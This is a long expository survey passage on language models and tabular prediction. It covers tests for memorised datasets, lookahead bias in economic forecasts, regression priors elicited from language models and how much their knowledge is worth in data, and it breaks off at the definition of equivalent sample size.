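Testing on held-out rows doesn't rule out memorization, because the model may have seen the whole table, including the test rows, during training. The Titanic dataset, for example, lists the ship's passengers and whether each one survived. A model may predict that a woman in first class survived because most such women did, or because it memorized her row. Only the general pattern would help it predict who survived another shipwreck.

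### Asking for the label directly

*TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the method. The researchers turned each row of a table into sentences, such as "The age is 42. The education is Master." The prompt then asked whether this person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and they compared the probabilities that T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, gave to "Yes" and "No". They tested T0 with no labelled examples and after fine-tuning it on a few.

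On nine public datasets, the method matched or beat gradient-boosted trees, a strong conventional method, until it had about 256 labelled examples. Hegselmann and colleagues credited the results without examples to the model's prior knowledge. But later tests found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had partly or wholly memorised three of the nine datasets, on income, diabetes and Californian house prices. T0 may not have memorised them, but its "prior knowledge" could include the answers. The team also made predictions from a US health insurer's claims records, which were not public, so memorised rows are unlikely to explain those results.

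### Continuing a table from its first rows

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) distinguish three things a model may have picked up from a dataset. Knowledge means facts about the dataset, such as its column names. Learning means that the model has picked up the statistical pattern in the data, so it can predict one column from the others. Memorisation means that it can reproduce particular rows in more detail than the pattern alone would allow.

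Their tests for memorisation use the fact that most public tables exist as plain text files, with one row per line:

1. The header test gives the model the first rows of the file and asks for the next ones, word for word.
2. The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
3. The feature completion test gives a row with one nearly unique value missing, such as a name or a long decimal, and asks for that value.
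4. The first token test gives several rows and asks only for the first token of the next one.

A model that passes must have seen the data, since no rule could produce the next patient's exact measurements. Failing doesn't rule out memorisation, because a different prompt might have brought out the table. For example, GPT-4 said in an ordinary chat that it did not know the column names of a FICO credit dataset, but it listed them once the prompt included column lists from other datasets.

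In a follow-up with the same main title, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) applied the tests to 11 datasets. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six that had been free online before 2021. On four of these (Titanic, a diabetes dataset, Wine and Iris), GPT-4 also reproduced random rows or values, so the researchers concluded that it had memorised essentially the whole table. Neither model passed any of the tests on the five newer or restricted datasets. Five open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, could mostly reproduce only the opening rows of the famous tables, apart from Iris. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) uses the same software and reports that 62% of its 13 public datasets had been partly memorised by at least one leading model.

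### Changing the table but not the problem

Bordt and colleagues presented each dataset in four formats to measure how much memorisation helps. The original format kept the data as published and named the dataset. The perturbed format changed digits that do not matter for the prediction and disguised names and ID numbers. The reworded format also renamed the columns without changing their meaning ("BMI" became "Body mass index"), rounded the numbers and left out the dataset's name. The last format removed all meaning by calling the columns X1, X2 and so on and putting every number on the same scale. The prompt always included 20 labelled rows. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

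| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Reworded | No names or units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 |
| Wine | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 |
| Iris | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 |
| Adult (1994 US census, income) | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| Diabetes | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 |
| ACS Income (2022 US survey) | 78 | 78 | 77 | 57 |
| ICU (intensive or intermediate care) | 69 | 71 | 71 | 55 |
| FICO (credit) | 67 | 67 | 68 | 59 |
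| ACS Travel (2022 US survey) | 62 | 62 | 65 | 48 |

On the five older datasets, accuracy fell by about 6 points on average between the original and reworded formats. Titanic alone accounts for half of that drop. Disguising the passengers' names and altering a few digits lowered GPT-4's accuracy there by 14 points, which is hard to explain unless it had been recalling passengers. The same changes made almost no difference on the four newer datasets. In the original format, GPT-4 beat logistic regression on Titanic (96% against 79%) but not on any of the newer datasets.

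Memorising a table does not guarantee good predictions from it. GPT-4 could reproduce random rows of the Diabetes table, yet it predicted the diagnosis correctly only 74% of the time. Asking for a diagnosis may not trigger recall of the row, much as a model can fail to recall a stored fact when asked about it in reverse.

The last column of the table is the best evidence for general knowledge. On ACS Income, GPT-4's score fell 20 points when the names of columns such as education and hours worked were hidden. GPT-4 had presumably not memorised those rows, so the names must have helped by indicating what the numbers meant. However, this version of GPT-4 had training data up to December 2023, after some of the "new" datasets had come out. The evidence that they were new to it is that tests found no sign of memorisation, but such tests can miss it.

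### Withholding a class

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Marta Garnelo and Wojciech Czarnecki used a newer probe that does not require the model to reproduce anything. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 labelled rows from a dataset, left out every row of one class, and asked it to label the missing rows. The Iris dataset, for example, contains measurements of three species of flower, so a prompt might show only two species, labelled 0 and 1, and ask about flowers of the third. A method that learns only from the prompt can answer only 0 or 1, so it must score zero against the original labels.

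Eight classical methods, including nearest neighbours and logistic regression, scored zero. Besides the breast cancer labels, Claude recovered the Iris labels almost perfectly and largely recovered the labels for Wine and for a table of genuine and forged banknotes. The columns were numbered rather than named, so if Claude was remembering these datasets, it recognised them from the measurements alone.

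Another possible explanation is that the model inferred the missing label from the prompt, which stated that labels are whole numbers starting from 0. If all the labelled tumours are 1s, a model could work out that a class 0 must exist and give that label to tumours unlike the examples. Rows from a missing class would be easy to spot, because conventional methods separate the classes in all four of these datasets almost perfectly. Memory is still the more likely explanation for Iris and Wine, since GPT-4 could also reproduce those tables. Repeating the probe on a newly invented table with equally distinct classes would show how much reasoning about missing labels contributes.

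### Predicting from the numbers alone

Garnelo and Czarnecki excluded those four datasets and four others on which no method beat guessing the most common class. On the remaining 11, two of which were artificial, Claude's average accuracy was 64%, about 42% of the way from the accuracy of guessing the most common class to that of the best classical method.

They then tested five explanations for this poor result, and the first four failed. Moving the classes further apart barely helped Claude, although the classical methods then succeeded. Claude could find and copy a column that contained the answer from among 60 others, so the text format was not the obstacle. Neither rounding the numbers nor asking for fewer predictions at a time made a difference.

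The fifth explanation was the number of columns. The researchers replaced each table's columns with random mixtures of them, first one mixture, then two, four and so on. More mixtures preserve more of the original information. As the number rose, all eight classical methods did as well or better, but Claude did worse. With 16 or more columns, it scored no better on most datasets than guessing the most common class. The same happened when the researchers spread simple two-column problems over as many as 64 columns without adding any information.

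With two columns, Claude's labels agreed on 91% of points with a simple method that gives each point the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. With more columns, none of 252 classical models agreed with Claude on more than 65% of predictions, and the researchers do not know what it was doing. Claude's own explanations were little help, because on 14 of 20 two-column problems the rule it gave did not match the data.

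Bordt and colleagues had seen a similar decline in GPT-4, so the weakness is not peculiar to one model. But both experiments removed the column names, so the models couldn't use general knowledge. They also allowed no tools, whereas a current model that can run code could fit a logistic regression. We can therefore infer little from the results about how well a model predicts when it knows that a column is a patient's age. They do show that when a model without tools does well on a wide table of unlabelled numbers, recall is a serious possibility.

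### Models trained on tables

Some developers train language models further on tables, hoping the models will learn to predict from any table. Gardner and colleagues made one such model, Tabula-8B, by training Llama 3 8B on about four million tables from the web. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Aditya Gorla and Ratish Puduppully re-examined it on 165 datasets. Its average accuracy was 63%, compared with 49% for always guessing the most common class. On 65 datasets, it did no better than that guess. For example, it predicted strokes with 95% accuracy, but predicting that nobody would have a stroke was just as accurate.

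Gorla and Puduppully then searched the training tables for the datasets the model had done best on. In one, the task is to predict whether each of 753 American women was in the labour force, and Tabula-8B got 99.6% of them right. All 753 rows were in its training data, with the answers. A search for exact copies could have missed them, because the column for the number of older children was named "k618" in one version and "kids618" in the other.

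Another dataset asks for the day of the week of an exercise session, given the date. None of its rows were in the training data, but 844 rows in unrelated tables contained both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday", so the model could have recalled the pair. This kind of contamination is almost impossible to remove by deleting test rows. A model that has memorized which past dates were Tuesdays can answer correctly for those dates, but it would need to do arithmetic for a date in 2031.

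Gorla and Puduppully also trained the same base model on general instructions with no tables. This raised its score on ordinary classification tasks from 47.7% to 58.6%, compared with 63.5% for Tabula-8B, so about two thirds of Tabula-8B's gain could have come from learning to follow instructions. They searched only the top datasets, so they could show contamination in those but couldn't rule it out in the rest.

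### Old datasets against new ones

Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) found much less memorisation. *Do You Even Need More Data?* introduced TabLens, a collection of 99 datasets for testing language models on tables with few labels. It includes 24 well-known real datasets and eight that came out after October 2024. The researchers tested whether models could recognise each of the 24 and fill in its missing cells, and only two looked memorised.

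Grushina and colleagues also compared scores on old and new datasets using the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With no labelled examples, the language models scored a few hundredths lower on the new datasets than on the old ones. GPT-4o-mini, for example, went from 0.73 to 0.66. With 16 labelled examples, TabPFN, a model for tables that learns mainly from artificial data, had a similar drop. The researchers therefore conclude that the new datasets are just harder.

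This is a better design than comparing old and new datasets alone, because TabPFN's scores show how much of the drop is due to difficulty. However, eight new datasets are too few to detect a modest effect. The five language models were GPT-4o-mini and four small or mid-sized open models, and more capable models may memorise more, since Bordt and colleagues found more memorisation in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. The study also replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. Deciding when to do so requires the labels, so a model that ranked cases at random would score above 0.5 on average, and the scores without examples look somewhat too good.

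The column names still mattered. When GPT-4o-mini was given no examples, replacing placeholders with real names raised its AUC from 0.63 to 0.68, and adding a description of the task raised it to about 0.73.

### Forecasting years the model has read about

Economic statistics have the same problem, except that the model may have memorized values by date rather than by row. Researchers often test forecasting by asking a model to predict past figures as if they were still unknown. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the last 20 daily values of the NASDAQ share index and asked for the next one. Its average error was 0.07% in 2020, before its training cutoff, and 1.30% in 2022, after it. Repeating the previous day's value gave an average error of 1.20% in 2022.

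Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for past economic figures, giving only the name of the series and the date. For dates from 1990 to September 2023, its unemployment rates were off by 0.03 percentage points on average and its growth rates by 0.15. For dates after its October 2023 cutoff, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95 points.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not work. The researchers told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters between then and its real training cutoff. For quarters after the real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. That figure covers only about five quarters, so it is probably two right answers out of five, but the similar accuracy before and after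 2010 is enough to show that the instruction failed.

Hiding names does not reliably stop a model from recognising a text either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the company, places, dates and numbers from the opening statement of an earnings call, in which executives discuss results with investors. GPT-4o still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It recognised every anonymised call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

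The researchers also argue more generally that, without further assumptions, no set of prompts to a model can reveal what it would have answered if its training text had stopped at an earlier date t. Let θ be the model's weights and θₜ the weights it would have had with that earlier cutoff. A fair test of forecasting from date t needs answers from θₜ, but only θ is available. If θ gives the right answer, it may have forecast well or remembered the outcome, and if it gives a wrong one, it may have forecast badly or imitated what a forecaster of the time would have written.

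The same applies to judgements that do not look like forecasts. A model trained on text about the 2008 crash may call a 2007 article on housing "negative" when a reader at the time would have called it optimistic. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. If it would, the model's answers about the period before its training cutoff are suspect.

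Asking a model whether it knows an outcome does not rule out recall. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5 denied knowing an economic outcome and then produced the correct value. Recall can also be partial. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that models recall recent statistics precisely but older ones less well, and sometimes blend the first published figure with later revisions. A check that looks only for exact matches with one version would miss these cases.

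Forecasts of the real future avoid the problem. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. When they had it forecast past periods, its forecasts were about as good as standard benchmarks. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) also collects estimates before the official figures come out.

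The drawback is that new data accumulate slowly, and a few months of forecasts can't separate skill from luck. Conditions also change. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of tests of trading programs, points out that a drop in performance after the cutoff does not by itself prove memorisation, since the market may have become harder to predict.

### Telling general knowledge from memorised rows

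*Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, argues that researchers can manage contamination in prediction problems by choosing the model and research design carefully. Lopez-Lira and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend models whose training text stops at a known date. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy comes from memorisation. Unlike the argument about θ and θₜ, the test needs assumptions about how memorisation affects a model's output, but researchers can apply it to forecasts already made.

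A score that includes answers from memorised rows overstates how well a model will predict new cases, where only its general knowledge helps. On Titanic, GPT-4's 96% was 16 points higher than its score once the rows no longer looked familiar. Memorised rows do help someone who wants the answers in an old table, but that person could look them up.

Altering irrelevant digits and identifiers disrupts recall of rows but shouldn't affect a model that relies on general knowledge. Removing the names and units stops a model from using most of its general knowledge, but it may still recognise a famous table from its numbers, as Claude may have done with Iris.

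Neither change reveals a third possibility, that the model has learned the statistics of one dataset without storing its rows. Given only the name and columns of the California housing dataset, GPT-3.5 could invent plausible entries. These were not copies, but the correlations between columns matched the real ones. This knowledge would help the model make predictions about other Californian houses from the same census but could mislead it about houses in Poland.

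Only data the model cannot have read, such as private records or tables published after its cutoff, will reveal memorisation. The comparison should also include a method with no access to the model's training text, as TabLens did with TabPFN, because the unseen datasets may be harder or easier than the familiar ones. Researchers who use language models to write priors run similar checks with anonymised variable names and recent housing data. How many labelled examples the model's remaining knowledge can replace is a separate question, and famous datasets are poorly suited to measuring it.

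## Regression priors written by language models

When a language model predicts the rows of a table directly, it may be repeating rows it has memorised. Some researchers therefore describe only the variables to the model, ask it for a numerical estimate of how strongly each one affects the outcome, and turn its answers into priors for an ordinary regression, which makes the predictions. The model has to get the size of each effect roughly right as well as its direction, whereas LMPriors used only yes-or-no judgements from the model.

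### From a description to a prior

A linear regression predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the features:

outcome = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + noise

Researchers usually standardise the variables first, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the coefficient β for floor area is 0.4, a house one standard deviation larger than average sells for 0.4 standard deviations more than an average-sized house with the same other listed features.

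For each coefficient, the researcher asks the language model for a best guess and a standard deviation. In Zou and Liu's version, the prompt casts the model as an expert statistician who does not see the data, describes the dataset and its features, and asks for one sentence of reasoning per feature. Each pair of numbers defines a normal prior. The researcher then updates the priors on the labelled rows:

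Sₙ = (S₀⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹

mₙ = Sₙ (S₀⁻¹m₀ + Xᵀy/σ²)

Here m₀ is the list of the model's guesses and S₀ is a matrix with their variances on its diagonal. X is the table of features, y the list of outcomes and σ² the variance of the noise. mₙ is the list of updated coefficients and Sₙ is their remaining uncertainty. With a single coefficient, this is the same weighted average as in the fertiliser example. The formula uses matrices because features are often correlated, so what the data show about one coefficient also affects the others.

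The researcher consults the language model once, not for every prediction, and ends up with a small regression whose coefficients a doctor can read.

### First results

Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) were among the first to prompt models directly for priors. In *Had enough of experts?*, they compared the models' answers about typical effect sizes in psychology with those of six researchers in the field, and their answers about December weather in 25 cities with historical data. They report that their framework, which also fills in missing data, can improve predictions and reduce the amount of data needed.

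In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) added rephrasing. They had a language model reword each of the prompt's two parts ten times, which gave 100 versions, and combined the 100 answers for each coefficient into one prior. They tested three models on one artificial dataset and five clinical ones. For every dataset and sample size, the prior from at least one model beat a standard uninformative prior, though a user would have to know in advance which model to use. On a heart disease dataset, GPT-3.5 mostly returned the uninformative prior.

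Their best evidence comes from private data that cannot have been in any model's training set. Sensors recorded the activity and physiology of 78 people with dementia at home, and clinicians labelled 371 days as positive or negative for urinary tract infection. With an elicited prior, the regression reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study than without one.

Capstick and colleagues also tested whether the model could do the updating itself by predicting from examples in its prompt. They asked it for predictions on random inputs and worked out which coefficients would have produced them. These implied coefficients were less informative than the priors the model wrote when asked directly, and on real data, adding examples to the prompt did not consistently change them as Bayes' rule requires. This supports using the model to write the priors and a formula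 to update them.

*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton and colleagues, 2025) examined the priors that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude suggested for two public datasets, one on heart disease and one on the strength of concrete. All three models gave the right direction of effect for every variable, for example that men are at higher risk of heart disease than women and that adding water weakens concrete.

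The models were much worse at judging how wide the priors should be. Each wrote a moderately informative set and a weak one, and on heart disease each put 60% or 65% of its confidence in the moderate set. Many of those priors were so narrow that they barely overlapped with what the data showed. In the weak sets for heart disease, ChatGPT and Gemini centred every prior on zero, which discarded the directions they had supplied. None of the priors improved predictions significantly. On the concrete dataset, the RMSE was 10.49 without a prior and 10.47 with the best one. Riegler and colleagues expected this, because the datasets were large enough to outweigh any reasonable prior.

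### How wrong a guess can be and still help

Zou and Liu's audit, from November 2026, asks when such a prior helps with small samples. They first work out the simplest case, in which the features are standardised and uncorrelated. Suppose the model's guess for a coefficient is off by δ, its prior has variance τ², and there are n labelled rows. The expected squared error of the updated coefficient is

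(σ⁴δ² + nσ²τ⁴) / (σ² + nτ²)²

Plain estimation from the data alone has an expected squared error of σ²/n. Multiplying out the condition that the first is no larger than the second and cancelling the common terms leaves a short rule. The prior helps, or at least does no harm, when

n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

In the fertiliser example, the noise variance is 1 and the prior variance is 0.04. If the guess is off by 0.2, δ² is 0.04 and 2τ² is 0.08, so the left side is negative and the prior helps at every sample size. If the guess is off by 0.5, the bracket is 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17. The prior then helps only while n is below 1/0.17, or about 5.9, so it helps with five rows but does harm with six. The table gives the expected squared errors.

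| Labelled rows | Data alone | Guess off by 0.2 | Guess off by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.033 | 0.179 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0080 | 0.0164 |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00098 | 0.00110 |

The bad guess does the most harm relative to plain estimation at about 37 rows, where it makes the expected squared error 1.86 times as large. With 1,000 rows, neither prior makes much difference. The stated width matters because, by the rule, a prior never does worse than plain estimation if its standard deviation is at least 71% of the actual error, since δ² is then at most 2τ².

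Plain estimation is a weak baseline with so few rows, though. Most statisticians would pull the coefficients towards zero, as ridge regression does. The language model's prior does better than a prior of the same width centred on zero only if its guess is closer to the true coefficient than zero is. The guess must therefore have the right sign and be less than twice the true coefficient. If the true coefficient is 0.1 and the model guesses 0.3, the prior centred on zero does better.

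### Results against stronger baselines

Zou and Liu compared the elicited priors with several priors centred on zero. The simplest has a fixed variance of 1. In others, which they call empirical Bayes, the data determine how strongly the coefficients are pulled towards zero, either together or one by one. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the priors for most of the main tests. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, wrote those for the New York data and nearly all of the additional experiments.

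The table gives the average RMSE over 100 random samples of 20 labelled rows. In the first California dataset, the researchers kept the real features but chose coefficients close to the real ones.

| Dataset | Centred on zero, variance 1 | Best prior centred on zero | Language model's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| California houses, artificial coefficients | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 |
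| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| California houses, real | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 |

On Diabetes, the language model's prior cut the RMSE by 13% compared with the fixed prior, but by only 0.8% compared with the best zero-centred prior, a difference that could be due to chance. *AutoElicit* used the fixed prior as its uninformative prior and included Diabetes among its datasets. Some of its reported gains may therefore come from shrinking the coefficients more strongly towards zero, which needs no language model. However, the comparison favours the classical priors, because Zou and Liu picked the best one for each dataset after seeing the results, which a user could not do.

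New York showed the clearest gain, a 5.8% reduction in RMSE. The advantage over the best classical method shrank to 3.4% with 35 sales and 2.2% with 50, and disappeared with 100. The researchers standardised the prices, so always predicting the average would give an RMSE of roughly 1. With 20 sales, the better regression was hardly more accurate than that.

On the real California data, the classical method, which adjusts each coefficient's prior separately, had a much lower RMSE than the language model's prior. Its whole advantage came from a few extreme test cases, which RMSE weights heavily. Among test cases within the range of the training data, the language model's prior had the lower RMSE, 0.686 against 0.722. The better choice here depends on whether typical houses or the largest errors matter more.

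### Where the guesses come from

California and Diabetes are standard teaching datasets, so their coefficients could have been in a model's training data. Zou and Liu used several controls to test what the guesses were based on.

The researchers first replaced the feature names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on. Claude then returned a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every coefficient, and Gemini's guesses were at or near zero. When the researchers forbade zero as an answer, Gemini chose signs by position. It always made the first coefficient positive, nearly always made the second negative and the third positive, and got the signs right about half the time. The benefit therefore comes from the names. This test can't show whether a model understands the names or remembers a table that contained them.

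Neither model could have memorized rows of the New York data, which cover 1,434 sales of one- to three-family houses between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after both models' training cutoffs. Either model could still have read a great deal about what makes New York houses expensive.

In another test on the same sales, Zou and Liu gave the columns neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. Gemini's guesses followed the descriptions in all 20 shuffles. One of the resulting priors gave an RMSE 10% higher than the fixed prior centred on zero, so mislabelled columns can make predictions worse. When Zou and Liu kept the real column names on 28 problems and shuffled only the descriptions, the guesses hardly changed on 17 of them, which suggests that a meaningful name affects the guesses more than its description does.

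The researchers also invented three problems from physics and economics, such as the drop in pressure along a pipe. The prompt described the setting and the range of each variable but left out the formula. Gemini got the sign of every relevant variable right and assigned exactly zero to every irrelevant one, but the sizes of its effects were clearly off. With 20 rows, its priors beat the classical method by 5.4% and 7.2% on two of the problems and tied on the third.

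### Why twenty answers are no better than one

If the errors in a model's answers were independent and had no shared bias, averaging twenty answers would cut the typical error by a factor of about 4.5, because the errors would partly cancel. *AutoElicit* collects 100 answers, and other proposed methods combine the priors of several AI agents.

Zou and Liu asked Gemini for 20 sets of guesses per dataset and measured how far the average was from the true coefficients. On Diabetes, the distance was 0.72 with either one answer or twenty. On the artificial California data, it rose from 1.15 with one answer to 1.16 with twenty. Rewording the prompt did not help either. The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers and paraphrases, and at 0.89 to 0.99 between Claude and Gemini. If the errors of every pair of answers correlated at 0.95, averaging twenty answers would reduce the typical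 error by only about 2%.

Much of the shared error arises because the models' guesses mostly follow each feature's simple association with the outcome, whereas a regression coefficient is the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. Large houses tend to have many rooms, and both floor area and rooms go with a higher price, but for a given floor area an extra room may add very little. Guesses based on the simple associations therefore count the same effect twice. On Diabetes, the guesses correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the slopes from regressions on one feature at a time, but at only 0.44 to 0.61 with the coefficients they were supposed to estimate. On the artificial California data, this mismatch accounted for 97% of the squared error.

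Zou and Liu tried to turn Gemini's guesses into coefficients that hold the other features fixed, without success. Telling Gemini to hold those features fixed and giving it all the correlations between the features changed little. Converting the guesses mathematically made predictions worse on every dataset. The guesses are quite good as simple associations, though. Centring the prior on one-feature slopes computed from the 20 labelled rows, instead of on the guesses, raised the RMSE by 7% to 13%.

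Agreement between answers can also make the prior too narrow. A method that treats 20 answers as independent experts adds up their precisions, which makes the prior 20 times as precise but no more accurate. On the Diabetes dataset, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true coefficients contained 76% with one answer and 10% with twenty. *AutoElicit* avoids this by blending the answers, which does not narrow the prior, but the extra answers do not improve accuracy.

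### Letting the data set the width

A model's stated standard deviations are a poor guide to the size of its errors. Claude's 95% intervals contained all ten coefficients on the Diabetes dataset but only four of ten on a breast cancer dataset. Gemini's contained nine and one, respectively. Hobor and colleagues (2026), whom Zou and Liu cite, found that the 95% intervals of eleven models contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time.

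Zou and Liu's remedy keeps the model's guesses and ignores its stated widths. A single variance τ² for all the coefficients comes from the data, as the value that makes the observed outcomes most probable. With uncorrelated features, there is a simple formula:

τ² = average squared gap between the data's estimates and the guesses − σ²/n

τ² is the average squared gap minus the amount that chance alone would produce, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose there are 20 rows and the noise variance is 1, so that chance accounts for 0.05. If the average squared gap is 0.06, τ² is 0.01, and the guesses get 83% of the weight in the final estimates. If the gap is 0.30, τ² is 0.25 and the guesses get 17%. Bad guesses lose influence because they disagree with the data.

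To measure the harm from bad guesses, the researchers drew the true coefficients at random, so that knowledge of the world could not help. With 20 rows of data, the prior with Claude's own widths raised the log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities, by 0.095 compared with the fixed prior centred on zero. Setting the width from the data cut this increase to 0.023. A robust mixture, which uses the data to divide the weight between the language model's prior and a vague one, cut it to 0.010. Neither method removed the harm completely, because 20 rows are too few to show reliably that a prior is bad. The fixed prior also does unusually well in this test because the true coefficients were scattered around zero.

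This protection reduced accuracy on the three datasets where the guesses were good. On those datasets, the model's own widths gave an RMSE 0.5% to 2.5% lower than widths set from the data.

### Eighteen more problems

Results on a handful of datasets may depend on who chose them. Zou and Liu wrote a selection rule before looking at any candidates and used it to pick 18 more public problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the priors. With 20 rows, its priors beat the best classical method on six problems, came close to it on eight and did clearly worse on four. The table shows the percentage change in RMSE against the best classical prior for the six better and four worse results, with negative numbers meaning improvement.

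| Problem | Model's own widths | Width set from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use of buildings | −7.4 | −1.5 |
| Concrete strength | −4.7 | −8.5 |
| Throat cancer survival (artificial records) | −2.9 | +4.4 |
| Bike sharing | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Auction verification | −2.0 | +0.7 |
| Istanbul stock exchange | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| Votes per head of population | +8.8 | +4.7 |
| Survival after a heart attack (artificial records) | +14.1 | +8.5 |
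| Air quality | +17.5 | +4.3 |
| Pollen | +57.4 | +1.9 |

The losses are much larger than the gains, and setting the prior's width from the data shrinks most of the losses and gains. The pollen and heart attack data are artificial, and their descriptions do not match how they were generated, so a model that relies on the descriptions has no basis for a good prior. The air quality and votes data are real.

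The researchers also designed a test that compares the guesses with a first estimate from the data to decide when to trust a prior. It rejected the pollen prior every time but accepted the air quality prior every time. The robust mixture was safer. Across all 40 combinations of external dataset and sample size, its error was never more than 7.5% above that of the best method they tried.

Stronger models might make better guesses. On the artificial California data, a newer Gemini model cut the distance to the true coefficients from 1.10 to 0.67, but it did no better on the breast cancer data. Zou and Liu did not run it on the external problems. Its errors still correlated at 0.91 or more with those of the other two models on all four datasets checked.

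### Predicting for a different population

Small samples are one reason to want a prior. Another is that a model may have to predict for people unlike those in its data, and more data from the original group can't show which relations hold in the new one. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, tested this second case on five public datasets in October. For example, they fitted a regression for cancer death rates to counties in the American South and tested it on the rest of the country, and fitted one for heart disease to patients in Cleveland and tested it on patients in Hungary and Switzerland.

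They asked each of 12 model variants for 50 complete sets of coefficients, used the average as the centre of the prior, and used cross-validation on the original population to set how strongly to pull the fitted coefficients towards it. The priors helped on four of the five datasets. The largest average reduction in squared error, on Boston house prices, was 7.9%, or about 4% in RMSE. On heart disease, the predicted probabilities improved but the ranking of patients did not. On the fifth dataset, which had 27,000 rows, cross-validation gave the prior almost no weight.

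To test whether the content of the priors mattered, the researchers also compared them with 24 kinds of corrupted prior, in which they moved the guesses to the wrong features or flipped their signs at random. The real priors did significantly better in 20 of the 24 comparisons. However, the researchers had included hints in the prompts about the expected signs of the most important coefficients, so the models' knowledge of the signs may have come partly from the prompts.

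There is less evidence for the stronger claim that such priors help a regression carry over to new populations. On Boston housing, heart disease and diabetes, the priors improved predictions for the original population at least as much as for the new one, so their benefit came from being a better shrinkage target than zero. The gain was specific to the change of population only on the cancer data, where it was 0.1% in the South and 3.9% elsewhere.

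The choice of language model and method for building the prior made a bigger difference than the average benefit. Among 48 combinations on Boston housing, the results ranged from 2.3% worse than ridge regression to 11.2% better, and every dataset had at least one combination that did worse than ridge. Cross-validation picked a combination that was 2.7% better than ridge on Boston housing. Across all the datasets, it avoided the worst combinations but didn't find the best.

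Langseth and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much the 50 answers varied, whereas *AutoElicit* uses the model's stated standard deviations. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same number all 50 times for four of the eleven Boston features, which fixed those coefficients almost regardless of the data. This worked well on the Boston data. On the cancer data, the coefficients with the most consistent answers were not the ones that carried over best, as one would expect if consistent answers can share the same mistake.

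### A survival analysis of 28 patients

Many medical questions will never have large samples. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (Evans, Felland et al., 2025) compares two schedules of radiation therapy for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Eight patients had the conventional schedule and twenty had a new one with fewer, larger doses. The study estimates the hazard ratio, which is the rate of death under the new schedule divided by the rate under the conventional one.

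ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each reviewed the literature and wrote a prior for this hazard ratio, with best guesses of 1.54, 1.10 and 1.07. A radiation oncologist judged the priors sensible. With an almost flat prior, the patients' data gave a hazard ratio of 2.76. With the chatbots' priors, the reported ratios were 2.74, 2.68 and 2.71, and the probability that the new schedule is worse stayed at about 97.5%. Evans and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the priors were suitably cautious, and they prefer chatbots to human experts for writing priors.

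The reported results do not fit the reported priors. Grok's prior was narrow, with 95% of its probability between 0.89 and 1.28, whereas the interval from the patients alone ran from 0.99 to 10.4. On the logarithmic scale the analysis uses, the prior is about forty times as precise as the data, so the combined hazard ratio should be close to Grok's estimate, at about 1.1. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for Gemini and 1.7 for ChatGPT. With Grok's or Gemini's prior, the probability that the new schedule is worse falls to roughly 84%. The software most likely did not apply the priors as the paper describes. If it had, the choice of chatbot would have changed the answer considerably, because 28 patients are too few to outweigh a narrow prior.

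## How much data a model's knowledge is worth

Grok's prior for the brain cancer trial was so narrow that it should have counted for as much as a trial with more than 1,000 patients, but that weight came only from Grok's stated confidence. Gao and colleagues propose measuring a model's knowledge by experiment instead. They test how accurately a language model predicts, then count how many real observations an ordinary learning method needs to predict as well. They call this count the equivalent sample size.

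### Where the two errors meet

The language model sees no examples of the outcome, so its average error, e_LLM, is a fixed number. The comparison algorithm, such as a random forest, learns from N observations, and its expected error, e_N, normally falls as N grows. The equivalent sample size is

N* = the smallest N for which e_N ≤ e_LLM

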